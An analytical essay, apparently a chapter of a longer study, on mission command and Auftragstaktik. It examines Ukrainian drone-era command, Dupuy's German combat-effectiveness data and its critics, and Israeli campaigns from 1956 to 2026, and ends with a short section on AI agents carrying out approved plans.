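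In The Strategy Bridge's *On the Initiative of Subordinate Leaders in War*, Panagiotis Gkartzonikas, the retired Greek general who reviewed Woide's book, is sceptical of the enthusiasts, whose view implies that an army of Soviet descent mastered mission command in a few years when others have struggled with it for decades. He suggests that people may be calling whatever works mission command. He also points out that an army can win without it, as the Red Army did against Germany.

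Gkartzonikas raises a doubt but offers no evidence from Ukrainian units to settle it. Zabrodskyi and colleagues are more concrete. They credit massed fire from two artillery brigades with blunting the attack on Kyiv, despite the public attention given to small teams with anti-tank missiles. Initiative may have helped Ukraine survive the first days, but it was not the only thing that stopped the Russians, and it was not clearly the main one.

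As the Ukrainian army grew, mobilised civilians and recalled officers, some of them trained in Soviet methods, replaced many experienced leaders who had been killed or wounded. In the 2023 counter-offensive, newly formed brigades struggled to coordinate attacks by more than a company or two at a time.

Complaints about control from above in the Ukrainian army became public in 2025. Bohdan Krotevych, a former chief of staff of the Azov brigade, accused the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, of micromanaging the army. In May Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Brigade, announced he was resigning over senseless tasks and needless losses. Both men had a grievance, but a reorganisation that began that year addressed some of the complaints they and others had made. Temporary headquarters had often taken battalions from their brigades to fill gaps elsewhere, leaving them under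 commanders who barely knew them. The reorganisation grouped brigades into permanent corps, each with its own commander and staff.

Practice still varied a great deal between brigades. Some, such as Khartiia, adopted NATO planning methods and reviewed each operation afterwards, while others kept much of the Soviet style. The claim that Ukraine practises mission command is therefore too general to be right or wrong.

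### Live video from drones

Small drones now let commanders watch fighting from a distance. Ukrainian brigade and battalion command posts commonly have a wall of screens showing live video, which they can share through Delta, the army's digital map and data system. During an assault, an officer several kilometres away may see an enemy soldier around the next bend of a trench and warn the attackers by radio. The attackers can see only a few metres and may be killed if they raise their heads to look further.

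This reverses the usual assumption behind mission command, that the people on the spot know more. For frightened soldiers with a few weeks' training, close direction from someone who can see the whole trench may well be the best form of command. Video also makes some false reports harder to sustain. Under a Ukrainian scheme, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and can spend them on drones they choose. This gives units more say over their equipment, but also a reason to prefer targets that score well over those that matter most to the plan.

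The same screens let a brigade commander or a general direct a squad, bypassing the officers in between. Those officers then get less practice, and the general has less time to decide where to send reserves.

Close direction also fails when units need decisions faster than the commander can make them. Suppose three platoons are attacking, each needs a decision every two minutes, and each decision takes the battalion commander one minute. The platoons then need three minutes of the commander's time in every two, so delays grow for as long as the attack lasts. If platoon leaders settle half of the problems themselves, they need only a minute and a half, which the commander can just about manage. A headquarters can add officers and screens, but somebody then has to make sure that the officers' instructions fit together.

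The picture from a drone is also incomplete. It does not show what is inside a cellar or under thick trees, or how tired the men are, and the drone can lose its link or run out of battery in the middle of an attack. In the autumn of 2025, Russian troops used fog to move into the city of Pokrovsk while Ukrainian drone operators could see very little. The defenders had to rely on what they could see and hear for themselves.

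## Whether Auftragstaktik explains German fighting power in the world wars

Soldiers and historians have long credited Germany's military successes to Auftragstaktik. Sigg (2011) notes in *Auftragstaktik* that admirers have called it the "secret of victory" behind German tactical and operational skill in the wars of unification and both world wars. They are right only if German troops fought better than their opponents, after allowing for numbers, weapons and terrain, and if their style of command was a main reason.

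### Dupuy's scores

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to measure how well the Germans fought. His best-known result was that, man for man, German ground soldiers inflicted casualties at a rate about 50 per cent higher than the British and American troops they fought. He said this held whether the Germans were attacking or defending. The *Washington Post* published the result in 1985, and The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) reproduces it.

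Much of his evidence came from Italy. His research group, HERO, compiled data on 60 engagements there between September 1943 and June 1944. The Dupuy Institute lists nine at Salerno, 20 on the Volturno, 11 at Anzio and 20 in the advance on Rome. For each engagement, Dupuy scored both sides' troops and weapons, adjusted the scores for conditions such as terrain, weather and prepared defences, and compared the result with what had happened. He called the unexplained remainder the combat effectiveness value, or CEV. Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, a study for the Pentagon, give a formula equivalent to this:

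CEV = (P₁/P₂) ÷ (S₁F₁/S₂F₂)

S is each side's scored strength, F is the adjustment for conditions, and P₁/P₂ is the ratio of combat power that the outcome implies. Dupuy judged the outcome by casualties, ground gained and how far each side accomplished its mission.

Suppose a German division has 60 per cent of its attacker's scored strength, and a good defensive position multiplies that by 1.5. Its expected power is then 0.9 times the attacker's. If it fights as though it had 1.2 times the attacker's power, its combat effectiveness value (CEV) is 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. That figure reflects command style, but also training, morale, leadership, luck and any error in the other numbers.

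Hartley and colleagues applied the method to 56 engagements and battles from both wars, nine or ten for each pair of opponents. A value above 1 means the Germans fought better.

| Germany against | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| Britain | 1.22 | 1.54 |
| Russia or the Soviet Union | 3.15 | 2.85 |

The figure of 0.49 comes from 1918, when fresh American troops fought a nearly exhausted German army that had just failed to win the war. If tiredness and despair can push the score that low, it measures much more than command style.

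The study also looked for features of each society that might predict the scores. Electricity output per head correlated with the average scores at 0.92, and pigs per head at 0.80. Each correlation rested on eight points, two of which set Germany equal to itself. The researchers warned that the result for pigs might be an anomaly. With so few countries, almost anything that distinguished Germany from Russia could appear to explain German effectiveness, and Auftragstaktik is one of many such differences.

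### Errors in the data

In *Colonel Trevor N. Dupuy and the Mythos of Wehrmacht Superiority* (1986), John Sloan Brown, an American officer who later became the US Army's chief of military history, attacked Dupuy's conclusion as a myth. The most detailed check of the data, however, suggested that Dupuy had underrated the Germans.

*CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943* (Zetterling, 1997) checked the database's engagements from September and October 1943 against German records. At Salerno, the database gave the 16th Panzer Division the equivalent of more than five extra artillery battalions. A map in the archives showed only one such unit south of Rome, apart from a battalion that belonged to another division. Overall, the database overstated German artillery by about 100 per cent. This made the Germans look less effective, because they had achieved the same results with fewer guns. In the example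 above, if the division had 50 per cent of the attacker's strength instead of 60, its CEV would rise from 1.33 to 1.6. Zetterling put the corrected German advantage in Italy at 1.4 to 1.5, compared with Dupuy's 1.2 to 1.3.

He also criticised the method. A division can get a low mission score because of its superiors' mistakes, as when the US 36th Division failed to cross the Rapido river under orders that may have been unrealistic. The values for defensive positions rested on professional judgement. If they were too low, Dupuy attributed to German soldiers' skill an advantage that came from the Italian hills, and if they were too high, he understated that skill. Almost all the German divisions in southern Italy that autumn were mechanised or parachute units, so the result may not apply to ordinary German infantry. Several were new or had been rebuilt after Stalingrad or Tunisia, though,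 so they were not all veterans.

Christopher Lawrence, who now directs the institute that Dupuy founded, accepted most of these points. But in *Response To “CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943”*, Lawrence (1997) pointed out an error in the opposite direction. The Germans did not count lightly wounded men who returned to duty from a division's aid station, while the Americans and British did. German losses were therefore 20 to 25 per cent higher than the returns showed, and HERO had never corrected for this. The effect on the CEV is smaller, because casualties are only one part of it. But if Dupuy's claim that the Germans had a 50 per cent advantage in inflicting casualties rests on the same returns, the correction cuts that advantage to between 20 and 25 per cent.

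Anderson (1998), in *More on the QJM/TNDM Italian Battles*, went back to the records for Salerno and found that the published list of units was wrong for both sides.

Lawrence later compared the results of dozens of division-sized engagements directly, without the model, and still found a German advantage (*War by Numbers*, 2017). The blog post *Criticism by Nigel Askey of the 'Myth of German superiority on the WW2 Eastern Front'* (2017) quotes Lawrence's conclusion that at Kursk, in July 1943, the Germans were better than the Soviets by a factor of about three in both attack and defence.

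Four books by US Army officers dispute the German advantage over the Americans. Keith Bonn's *When the Odds Were Even* (1994) examines the fighting in the Vosges mountains in the winter of 1944–45, which the Americans won even though bad weather and steep forests deprived them of much of their air and tank support. Lawrence replies in The Dupuy Institute's *Response 2 (Performance of Armies)* (2018) that none of these critics assembled a significant body of data, and that nobody objected when Dupuy rated the Israelis above the Arab armies they fought. Lawrence has a stake in the argument, but he is right that one campaign cannot refute an average. The Germans probably did have an advantage over the Western Allies in Italy, though the errors are too large to trust the second digit of the estimates. Their advantage over the Red Army in 1943 was much bigger.

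### Van Creveld and Samuels

Martin van Creveld's *Fighting Power* (1982) set out to explain Dupuy's figures, taking them as its starting point, so it does not independently confirm them. It compared how the German and US armies organised, trained, rewarded and punished their soldiers. The Germans tried to send replacements to the front in groups that had trained and travelled together, whereas the Americans sent them individually, and a man might join a company during a battle without knowing anyone in it. The US Army also sent many of its best-qualified recruits to technical and support jobs instead of the infantry.

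Van Creveld valued Auftragstaktik highly, but he saw it as one part of a system designed around the fighting soldier. His comparison cannot show how much that part contributed, because the two armies differed in a dozen ways and any of these could have produced the gap in fighting power.

Samuels gives command a more central role. His *Command or Control?* (1995) compares the British and German armies from 1888 to 1918 and traces their command styles to different beliefs about war. German officers expected chaos and delegated, while British officers expected order and tried to impose it. He suspects that senior British commanders before 1914 tended towards umpiring instead. They turned to restrictive control once the war filled their army with amateurs.

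The comparison is therefore partly between an army that had prepared for a mass war and one that had not. Samuels suggests that rapid expansion also pushed the Americans into restrictive control in 1941–42. His account fits the British disasters of 1916 and March 1918 better than the last hundred days of the war, when the British and their allies drove the Germans back with closely planned attacks.

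### Other explanations

After 1919 the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers. It could choose its recruits carefully, and it trained many of them to do the job of someone a rank or two higher. When the army expanded in the 1930s, it therefore had a core of unusually well-prepared officers and sergeants, who would have been an asset under any style of command.

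The historian Jörg Muth regards officer education and Auftragstaktik as inseparable. In an article for The Strategy Bridge, he writes that for 20 years American schools graded officers largely on reciting manuals. By the time the schools had adopted the German method of applying a procedure to new situations, the Germans were replacing it with role-playing, free war games and cases that forced a decision. In his book *Command Culture* (2011), Muth connects Auftragstaktik with the German army's efforts to stamp out bullying in its cadet schools, since the army wanted officers who could think for themselves.

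To show the result, he cites an American intelligence report from the Mediterranean in 1944. An American regiment needed three days of hard fighting, with overwhelming artillery and close air support, to take one German position. The defenders were an understrength battalion made up of three broken units, commanded by a 22-year-old lieutenant who had taken over two days earlier, after all his superiors had died.

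This is good evidence that a junior German officer could take over a much bigger job. It is weaker evidence for Auftragstaktik, because the lieutenant may have had orders to hold the position and carried them out well. If education and command style are inseparable, as Muth believes, nobody can say how much credit each deserves.

Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who drew on interviews with German prisoners, argued in 1948 that most soldiers fought more out of loyalty to the small group of men around them than out of Nazi belief. Van Creveld's account of replacements supports this. Omer Bartov objected in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that losses on the Eastern Front destroyed such groups within months, yet the divisions went on fighting. He gave more weight to ideology and brutal discipline.

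German discipline was savage in the Second World War, when military courts had at least 15,000 soldiers executed, while the US Army executed one man for desertion. Fear may have kept men in their trenches, but it does not easily explain skilful counter-attacks. In the First World War the Germans executed only 48 of their soldiers and still scored above the British and far above the Russians.

Fighting on the defensive explains less of the German advantage than one might expect. The Allies did most of the attacking in Italy, and Dupuy may have misjudged how much this disadvantaged them. But in Zetterling's corrected data, German scores tended to be higher when the Germans attacked, though he treats this as a hypothesis because he had only 20 engagements. The Kursk figures suggest the same, since the Germans also had an advantage there when they attacked.

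### How often the Germans used it

Auftragstaktik can explain German fighting power only if the German army used it. Marco Sigg's book, published in German in 2014, follows Auftragstaktik from 1869 to 1945 and examines three divisions on the Eastern Front in detail: the 385th, the 10th and the elite Grossdeutschland. Ångström (2025) reviews the Swedish translation in *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik* ("What every officer should know about mission command").

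As Ångström summarises it, the Germans used Auftragstaktik as an emergency solution. It let an officer seize a sudden opportunity when he could not reach his superior, or when planning and exercises had given him good reason to think he knew what the superior would want. Normally the army planned systematically and directed its battles through a strict hierarchy. This fits the close supervision that Sigg found at lower tactical levels.

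The three divisions Sigg studied fought in 1942 and 1943, and Lawrence found a threefold German advantage at Kursk during that period. If junior officers seldom acted independently, their independence can hardly have produced most of that advantage. Defenders of the usual account could answer that Soviet junior officers had even less freedom, that these divisions were untypical, or that a rare act of initiative may decide a battle. Any of these may be true, but they support a much more modest claim than that Auftragstaktik was the "secret of victory".

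Senior commanders used their freedom far more, often to go beyond their orders. Sigg blames ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher headquarters and a constant tendency to overrate what an attack could achieve. He wonders whether a special mentality among cavalry and tank officers was responsible. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, agrees that the tank forces had a distinctive culture, but points out that most German generals came from other branches and that aggression was common throughout the army.

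This culture encouraged officers to lead from the front and take risks, and those who did died in large numbers. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the 20th Panzer Division reported that it had lost half the officers in its infantry brigades. An army that relies on trained judgement cannot replace such officers quickly, so the practice depleted the officers it depended on.

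### From the trenches to Hitler's headquarters

The practice also changed over time. Stahel cites research by Tony Cowan suggesting that trench warfare reduced the use of Auftragstaktik on the Western Front from 1917. Defending against huge artillery attacks required headquarters to coordinate guns, reserves and supplies along a wide front. Yet in the same period the Germans gave squads and storm troops more freedom in how they fought, so no single description fits German command in 1917 and 1918.

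Hitler's interference mostly affected the higher levels. In December 1941 he forbade the forces outside Moscow to retreat and took personal command of the army. Günther von Kluge, who led Army Group Centre that winter, sometimes enforced the order rigidly and sometimes allowed withdrawals on his own authority to avert disaster. In July 1942 Hitler dismissed Fedor von Bock, an army group commander, after disagreements over the advance into southern Russia. Robert Citino's *Death of the Wehrmacht* (2007) treats that year as the end of the old independence of German commanders, as radio helped the high command direct operations from a distance.

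The Germans still scored well in Dupuy's Italian engagements, which all come from 1943 and 1944, after this independence had been restricted. This is only weak evidence against the idea that independence was the main source of German fighting power, because an order forbidding an army group to retreat did not specify how a company should recapture a hill.

### Two lost wars

Muth's critics often point out that Germany lost both wars to armies that mostly commanded differently. He replies that an army should copy whatever works, and concedes that Germany was never strong in strategy after the elder Moltke.

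Dupuy's formula shows how a better army can lose. The Germans' CEV of 1.23 against the Americans is cancelled out if the Americans have 23 per cent more scored strength, other things being equal. Even a CEV of 2.85 against the Soviets would not be enough if the Soviets had three times the strength at the decisive point, which their staffs were good at arranging. Germany's defeat therefore does not prove that its tactics were poor, but it does suggest that any advantage Auftragstaktik gave was small compared with what industry, manpower and allies could provide.

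Senior commanders' freedom may also have contributed to the defeats, as it did at the Marne, although it helped at Sedan. Ångström credits Sigg with considering such harms. He complains that most writers mention only the opportunities lost through detailed orders and ignore the needless casualties and delays that initiative can cause. He also praises Sigg for separating the style of command from the result, which avoids the judgment by hindsight that Crane criticized.

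There is reasonably good evidence for the German tactical advantage, but not for the role of Auftragstaktik in it. Auftragstaktik probably helped, above all by preparing officers to take over when plans failed or superiors were lost. Showing that it was a main cause would require comparing the performance of German units with similar men, training and weapons but different amounts of freedom, and Sigg's three divisions are too few for that.

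### Whether another army can copy it

In *The German Way of War* (2005), Citino traces the independence of Prussian commanders to a bargain between the king and his nobles, who served him but expected to run their own commands. Because he sees this independence as a custom of the nobility long before it was a technique, he doubts that another army can acquire it by translating a manual.

Muth is more hopeful, but only if the army changes to fit the command culture, including how it selects and educates its officers. Without these changes, he writes, mission command in the US Army exists only on paper. The two men disagree less about how hard it is to adopt mission command than about whether an army could do it.

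Sigg advises against equating the historical practice with the modern one. Before 1945 the German army valued Auftragstaktik purely for its military results. According to Sigg, today's Bundeswehr favours it mainly because it suits the ideal of the soldier as a "citizen in uniform", a reason that does not depend on whether Dupuy's scores are right.

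## What initiative depends on: the Israeli army from 1967 to 2006 and since

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) developed a strong habit of independence within a decade of their founding in 1948, although Citino doubted that another army could acquire the Prussian one. In *Mission Command in the Israel Defense Forces*, Avidor (2021), a retired Israeli brigadier general, connects this habit with the army's roots in underground and partisan groups. He also credits the way the army chooses officers. Everyone starts in the ranks, and each promotion depends on proven ability in the job below. Moshe Dayan, who became chief of staff in 1953, said he would rather hold back eager officers than prod reluctant ones.

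### The Mitla Pass, 1956

On 29 October 1956 Israel opened its Sinai campaign by dropping 395 paratroopers near the Mitla Pass, which Time's *100 Hours* puts 45 miles from the Suez Canal. Ariel Sharon brought the rest of his brigade overland and asked to take the pass. The general staff twice told him not to advance. According to Weapons and Warfare, neither Sharon nor his officers knew that the drop was meant to give Britain and France a pretext to intervene. Taking the pass would not strengthen that pretext.

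On 31 October a visiting staff officer let Sharon send a patrol, provided it avoided serious fighting. Sharon sent two companies in half-tracks, with tanks. Egyptian soldiers in caves above the road trapped them, and the paratroopers fought until dark to get them out. The fighting killed 38 of the brigade's men, and the brigade then left the pass because there was no need to hold it.

Dayan wrote in his campaign diary that it bothered him more when units did too little than when they did too much. He objected mainly that Sharon had called the attack a patrol, and he regretted that his officers did not trust him enough to disobey him openly. The general staff had withheld the reason for its order, so Sharon could not tell how little the pass was worth, but he knew that he had asked to attack and been refused.

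That same week, the general in charge of Southern Command sent an armoured brigade into battle about a day early. Dayan had wanted the opening to look like a raid until the British and French joined in. He was furious but let the brigade continue, and it fought very well. Sharon and the general had both put the same diplomatic timetable at risk, but people remember only Sharon's decision as a blunder.

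### Optional control in 1967

After the confusion of 1956, the army supervised its commanders more closely but still let them take the initiative. Van Creveld called the 1967 system "optional control". Divisional commanders ran their own battles, while headquarters followed them closely enough to step in when it chose. Avnery describes an army that believed in improvisation and, instead of a master plan, had many limited contingency plans that it could combine as needed.

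Two of the most important actions of the Six-Day War followed detailed plans, however. According to an Egyptian journalist's analysis, recounted in Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, the Israelis launched their opening air strike between 8.30 and 9 a.m., when they knew Egypt's air defences were exposed, and destroyed nearly its whole air force on the ground within three hours. That night Sharon, now a divisional commander, attacked the fortified position at Abu Ageila, which blocked the central road across Sinai. His infantry crossed the dunes to reach the end of the Egyptian trenches, paratroopers landed by helicopter near the guns, and tanks attacked from the front. The infantry carried coloured lights so that the tank crews would not shoot them. Sharon's superior offered to delay the attack until daylight, when aircraft could help, but Sharon kept to his plan.

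Improvisation mattered more in the pursuit that followed, against an army that had lost its air cover and much of its leadership. Dayan, by then minister of defence, had wanted to stop short of the Suez Canal, but his troops reached it on the fourth day of the war. Israel had 250,000 men and 1,000 tanks against about 300,000 men and nearly 2,000 tanks on the Arab side. It won in six days, with 983 of its soldiers killed.

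### The counter-attack of 8 October 1973

On the evening of 7 October 1973, the day after Egypt's army crossed the canal, Chief of Staff David Elazar flew to Sinai with a cautious plan. Avraham Adan's division would attack from north to south, staying at least three kilometres from the canal to avoid the Egyptians' anti-tank missiles. Sharon's division would wait in reserve. Nobody was to approach the Israeli forts on the canal, or cross it without Elazar's permission. Sharon arrived after the meeting had ended and proposed a bolder attack to Shmuel Gonen, the head of Southern Command, who preferred it to Elazar's.

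Gawrych follows the plan's collapse through the next day:

1. Shortly after midnight, Gonen told Adan to approach the forts and prepare for a possible crossing.
2. Just before eight, Gonen kept back one of Adan's three brigades to stop an Egyptian attack. Another was still on its way, so Adan began a divisional attack with 50 tanks.
3. These tanks took the wrong road and missed the Egyptian flank, so they later had to attack head-on.
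4. Soon after ten, Southern Command reported that the Egyptian army was about to collapse. Elazar was in a cabinet meeting and dealt with Gonen through an assistant. Without speaking to Gonen himself, he approved a crossing and let Sharon leave for the south.
5. Adan asked for one of Sharon's battalions to protect his flank. Gonen agreed, but Sharon refused to hand it over.
6. At eleven, a battalion of some 25 tanks attacked and lost 18 within minutes. At half past one, another 25 charged and also lost 18. The battalion covering them belonged to a different brigade and had no direct radio link with them.
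7. At 2.45 p.m. Gonen called Sharon back, too late to save the attack.

Adan's division started the day with 183 tanks and ended it with about 100. His subordinates had plenty of freedom, but the aim changed several times, and Gonen himself had departed from his superior's intent. Shared understanding helps only when it is accurate, and nearly all the commanders shared the mistaken expectation that the Egyptians would break as they had in 1967. Adan later wrote that they had been prisoners of their own doctrine, which called for attacking quickly and carrying the fight into enemy territory.

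On 9 October Elazar ordered the Sinai front to avoid costly battles. Sharon attacked repeatedly anyway and lost about 50 tanks. Elazar was furious but did not dismiss him, because Sharon was a talented commander with friends in the political opposition. Instead he replaced Gonen by putting the former chief of staff Haim Bar-Lev over him. Gonen's position had been awkward from the start, because Sharon and Adan had both once been his superiors.

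A week later Sharon led the Israeli crossing of the canal, which turned the war in Sinai in Israel's favor. He had foreseen the need for a crossing years earlier and had a staging area built for it. Small Wars Journal calls the campaign up to this phase a textbook case of mission command, with clear intent from above and discipline from Sharon. That description fits the crossing better than the two days when Sharon refused a battalion and ignored an order to conserve his tanks.

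### Lebanon, 1982

In June 1982, when Sharon was minister of defence, the cabinet approved an operation reaching some 40 kilometres into Lebanon, but within about a week the army was at Beirut. Freilich judges in *Getting it wrong in Lebanon* that the results of Israel's wars there were far from what its leaders intended.

Initiative still worked well in some brigades. Avidor singles out Yoram Yair as a commander who did not wait for instructions. Yair's paratroopers landed from the sea north of Sidon and fought through the hills to Beirut. Units facing the Syrian army had a harder time because the government widened the war step by step. Officers who had orders to avoid the Syrians one day had to attack them the next. They could not act on a purpose that their superiors were keeping from the cabinet or had not yet settled. On the night of 10 June a tank battalion drove into a valley near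 Sultan Yacoub without knowing that Syrian troops held it. It spent the night surrounded, and about 20 Israelis died.

In July Colonel Eli Geva, an armoured brigade commander, asked to give up his command rather than lead his men into Beirut, where he expected many civilian deaths. The army dismissed him. Like Saldern at Hubertusburg, he refused to take part. Mission command neither covers nor forbids such a refusal.

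### Six years of policing

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia armed movement, killed three Israeli soldiers and captured two others in a cross-border raid. Israel responded with air strikes and later ground attacks. The war lasted 34 days and killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon. The Jerusalem Post's *The Winograd C'ttee* lists 117 Israeli soldiers and 52 Israeli civilians dead. Thirty-three of the soldiers died in a final two-day push towards the Litani river that failed to achieve its aims. Kober (2018) quotes Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, asking why an army whose predecessors had won in six days could not clear the ground south of the Litani with two divisions.

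The government appointed the Winograd Commission (2008) to investigate the war. According to Ynet's *Winograd*, the commission found serious failings in the high command, particularly in the ground forces, and concluded that the army had put its soldiers' safety above operational needs. Moshe Kaplinsky, deputy chief of staff during the war, was responsible for part of what went wrong, so his admissions are more persuasive than his excuses. His *The IDF in the Years before the Second Lebanon War* starts with the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The army moved most of its regular troops to the West Bank and Gaza to stop suicide bombings, which it did very successfully.

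Regular units used to alternate three months of training with three months of operational duty. During the uprising, some spent ten months on duty and then had about five weeks of "something like training", so training fell from half their time to about a tenth. The army cut its training budget by half between 2001 and 2006, and the reserves' share by 70 per cent. In 2003 reservists did not train at all. Some battalion commanders who went into Lebanon had never led a tank battalion before.

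The army also acquired habits that suited policing. If the weather was bad, a unit in Nablus could arrest its suspect a day later, so commanders learned to wait for the right conditions. In Lebanon a division commander postponed an attack because of the weather. Brigade commanders also learned to stay in the rear, where they could combine intelligence from many sources. This was sensible in the West Bank, especially after gunmen in Hebron killed a brigade commander who had gone forward in November 2002. But in 2006 the public derided "plasma commanders", who followed the fighting on plasma screens. Kaplinsky thinks the nickname is unfair, because the officers' superiors had taught them to command that way, but he admits that some stayed too close to their screens.

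Meanwhile, a research institute within the army had developed a planning method whose vocabulary came partly from architecture and French philosophy. One divisional order in 2006 reportedly called for a "swarmed, multi-dimensional, simultaneous attack". A battalion commander could not tell from this which village to take or by when. Kaplinsky says the language never spread beyond a small group, and that an exercise in 2004 had already revealed misunderstandings between headquarters. Wegman, in *A Distorted Self-Image*, also says the new language made the troops' tasks less clear.

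The senior command did little to show that the rules had changed. It did not call up the reserves at the start, and it kept holding the meetings it had used to approve individual raids. Kaplinsky recalls a story from 1973 about a tank commander under Syrian air attack who asked whether he was allowed to drive on the paved road, which peacetime rules forbade. He writes that in 2006 the whole army took a long time to realise that such rules no longer applied.

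### The crossing of the Saluki

In the final push, an armoured brigade advanced across the Saluki, a steep valley south of the Litani. The army had called off an earlier attempt, which gave Hezbollah's anti-tank teams time to prepare and a good idea of the route. On the night of 11 August, infantry landed or climbed onto the high ground near the village of Ghandouriyeh to cover the crossing. The tank crews understood that the infantry held the heights, and they set off in a column of 24 tanks.

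The infantry held only part of the high ground. An explosion disabled the leading tank and badly wounded the battalion commander. Missiles then struck the column from several directions, hitting 11 tanks. Eight tank crewmen and four infantrymen died in the battle. Many crews did not use their smoke launchers, which might have hidden them. Some crews had spent recent years patrolling Palestinian towns on foot, and tanks and infantry had hardly trained together.

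More freedom for the battalion commander would have helped only if he had known that the heights were not secure. A direct radio link to the infantry, or a rule that the tanks must wait for the infantry's signal, would have helped more. The crossing needed the close coordination that Thompson thought units should work out under one local commander, but these units had barely practised it. *The IDF implementing lessons learned from the Second Lebanon War* confirms that the army had trouble with attacks at short notice throughout the war.

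### Did mission command fail?

*Transforming Command* (Shamir 2011), a comparison of the American, British and Israeli armies, describes mission command as a contract between commander and subordinate that depends on trust. In 2006 neither side could meet its obligations, because superiors did not give clear tasks and many subordinates lacked the training to carry them out.

| Condition | In 1967 | In 2006 |
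|---|---|---|
| Training in large units | Regular exercises for tank and infantry brigades | A few weeks a year or none |
| A plan to start from | Many contingency plans | No operational plan ready for the sector |
| A clear aim | Destroy Egypt's army in Sinai | Shifted during the war |
| A common language | Plain tasks | Terms that few officers understood |
| Commanders' position | Usually well forward | Some at screens in the rear |

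Supporters of mission command can therefore say that the army did not really try it. Taken too far, this defence puts the method beyond criticism, because any army that fails can be said to have lacked some condition. But detailed orders also require a finished plan, a clear aim and troops who can carry them out, so they would have failed too. The lack of those basics explains more of the result than either style of command does.

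The next campaign partly supports this. When Israel attacked Hamas in Gaza in December 2008, the troops had rehearsed their plans, from division level down to individual soldiers, and Kaplinsky thought they did much better. But Hamas was a weaker opponent than Hezbollah, and he credited the preparation rather than any new freedom for junior officers.

Israeli writers disagree about how strong the tradition still is. Avidor says that the shift to mission command comes naturally in war and that very few commanders wait for instructions. That is hard to reconcile with Kaplinsky, who lists initiative among the things the army lacked in 2006. Kober (2017), in *The 1967 Model of War*, thinks mission command became less relevant as the army came to rely on firepower instead of manoeuvre, while officers kept endorsing it without practising it. *The rise and decline of ‘optional control’ in the IDF*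 (2017) attributes the decline to changes in Israeli society, the kind of operations the army conducts, poor military education and new technology.

The IDF officially declared mission command its preferred style only in 2013, long after its most famous successes with it. Its 2012 definition allows detailed command in some conditions. The IDF's published command principles include simple common language and each commander's "option and duty" to depart from the original plan. Avidor admits that higher headquarters may restrict this freedom in minor operations and those under public scrutiny, which make up most of what the army does between wars. Shamir, like General Townsend, wants soldiers to practise mission command in everyday life, according to the U.S. Army's *Expert*.

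### Improvised defence on 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups broke through the fence around Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The army's inquiries, most of which it published in early 2025, found that it had no plan for an attack on that scale and that its Gaza Division lost control of the area for hours. Soldiers, police and retired officers drove south without orders and joined the fighting. They saved many lives, but nobody could send them where the need was greatest. They went to the fighting they heard about and could miss villages that nobody was reporting from. The army found that its first troops reached the kibbutz of Nir Oz about 40 minutes after the last attackers had left.

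Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF probe*, summarises a later inquiry into the Paga outpost, near the kibbutz of Be'eri. The company there had prepared mainly for disturbances along the fence and had never drilled for a large raid. Rocket fire began at 6.29 a.m., and nine attackers entered the outpost at 6.55. The outpost's commander organised a defence with very few weapons, and at 7.49 he led several soldiers out under fire to fetch an anti-tank weapon. He and other leaders died in the first hours, and the company commander could not reach the outpost. Most air strikes did little good because the aircraft and the troops could not coordinate. Eighteen soldiers died in the area, and the attackers abducted two more.

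The inquiry concluded that the army had failed to defend the outpost. The defenders had shown ample initiative, but they could not improvise weapons, fortifications or a link to the air force.

The army's leaders have since blamed attitudes as well as plans. Israel National News' *IDF Chief* (2026) reports that Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, said an "it will be fine" mentality had contributed to the disaster. Roni Numa, a retired general who investigated the failures, attributes the intelligence failure to reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

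These findings come mostly from the army's own investigations. In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers judged fewer than half of the inquiries it reviewed fully satisfactory. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that Israel was still waiting for a state commission three years after the attack, and that the government's critics feared that evidence would be lost.

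### Discipline in the Gaza war

The long war in Gaza that followed raised the opposite concern, that junior leaders had too much freedom. In March 2025 Israeli troops in Rafah killed 15 Palestinian rescue and aid workers. The army's inquiry found professional failures, breaches of orders and incomplete reporting, and the army dismissed the unit's deputy commander. The Palestinian Red Crescent, which lost eight of its medics, rejected the inquiry's account.

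In the summer of 2026, soldiers of the Givati infantry brigade collectively refused orders. In *The Givati mutiny is a warning from an army worn down*, Hazut (2026) argues that Israeli officers still lead bravely from the front but have lost "the courage to command". He writes that guilt over 7 October made senior officers reluctant to restrain the troops, and that politicians attacked them when they tried. Many junior leaders also had more combat experience than the generals. Dayan preferred officers he had to hold back, but that approach assumes the superior has enough authority to restrain them.

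Hazut also blames exhaustion. He cites an American study from the Second World War that found discipline deteriorates badly in units after 60 days of continuous combat. The army's researchers circulated the study among senior commanders in December 2023, but it caused an uproar and the army shelved it.

Other critics think the senior command interfered too much. Michael Puah (2026), in *A Chief of Staff on the Political Front*, sees the punishment of Givati soldiers as part of a wider policy against religious Israelis and wants the generals to stop "re-educating" their fighters and concentrate on winning. Yehoshua (2026), in *After three years of war, restoring discipline requires leadership*, thinks the soldiers crossed a red line, but that their commanders were also wrong to expect a single order to undo the habits of three years of fighting.

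## What this implies for AI systems that carry out approved plans

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Often the agent proposes a plan, a person approves it, and the agent carries it out alone. Like the battalion at the bridge, the agent can discover halfway through that the facts have changed. It can then keep to the plan, change it, or stop and ask.

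Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, wants officers to treat AI agents as subordinates and command them by intent. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), he describes running dozens of agents in his basement to search for underpriced computer hardware. He thinks a subordinate should be able to carry out the commander's intent even when the two can't communicate. He admits that his hobby does not translate to combat, and the military pilot programs he proposes would exclude lethal force.

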